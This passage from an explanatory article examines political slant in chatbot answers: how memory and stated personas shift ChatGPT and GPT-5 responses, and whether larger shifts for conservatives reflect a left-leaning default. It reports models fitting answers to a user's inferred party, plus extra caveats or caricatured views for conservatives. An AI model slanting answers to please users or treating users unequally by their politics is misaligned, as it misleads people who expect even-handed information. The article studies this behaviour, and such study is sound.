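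Memory shifted answers in the same direction as the asker cues did, but by much less. It moved ChatGPT's answers by less than 2% of the judges' scale, while GPT-5's score on the Political Compass moved by almost 40% of the scale's length when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The comparison is rough, because the models and questions differed and a user's past conversations may contain few political clues. Still, researchers shouldn't use the shift after an explicit cue to estimate the shift in an ordinary account.

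Averages can hide large individual changes. The rating of one answer to a Michigan Democrat, whose main concern was the protection of democracy, went from a neutral 0 without memory to −3 with memory. For an Ohio Republican who asked about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. Both answers moved toward the user's party, but the Republican's became more neutral and the Democrat's less so. If a model's default answers lean left, adapting equally to both users can move a conservative's answers closer to the centre and a progressive's further from it.

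The results are preliminary, and the average of 0.10 combines Democrats and Republicans, so it can't show whether memory affects one party's supporters more. But unlike any persona survey, the audit provides direct evidence that users with different politics can get answers with different slants.

### Two readings of the same shift

A larger shift under the conservative persona could mean that the model serves conservatives worse. Most users never write a persona prompt, so they get the model's default answers. If those lean left, progressives get answers close to their own views without asking, while conservatives have to state what they want. Even then, conservatives may get extra caveats, as the *IssueBench* results suggest, or a caricature of their views, as in many of the comparisons with real partisans.

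The other reading is that the model is adapting as asked. If a model's default leans left, equal shifts would be a defect. If the model in the worked example started at 2.0 and moved only 0.4 points in each direction, it would match real progressives exactly, but its conservative persona would score 2.4, one point to the left of real conservatives. A user who wants to know how conservatives would answer needs the larger shift.

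Both readings can be true of one model. In the original worked example, the conservative persona made a necessary shift and then overshot. The model needed to move 1.4 points to match conservatives and only 0.4 to match progressives, which is evidence of a slanted default if the midpoint between the groups is the right standard. Hagendorff, who regards a left lean as a consequence of training models to be harmless and honest, would reject that standard.

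The defence that a model is only adapting to the user is weaker when the model responds to a passing mention of the user's politics or a record of old conversations. People also don't seem to want answers fitted to their politics. Andrew Hall, a researcher on the study of 10,000 Americans, told Schaul that participants preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party.
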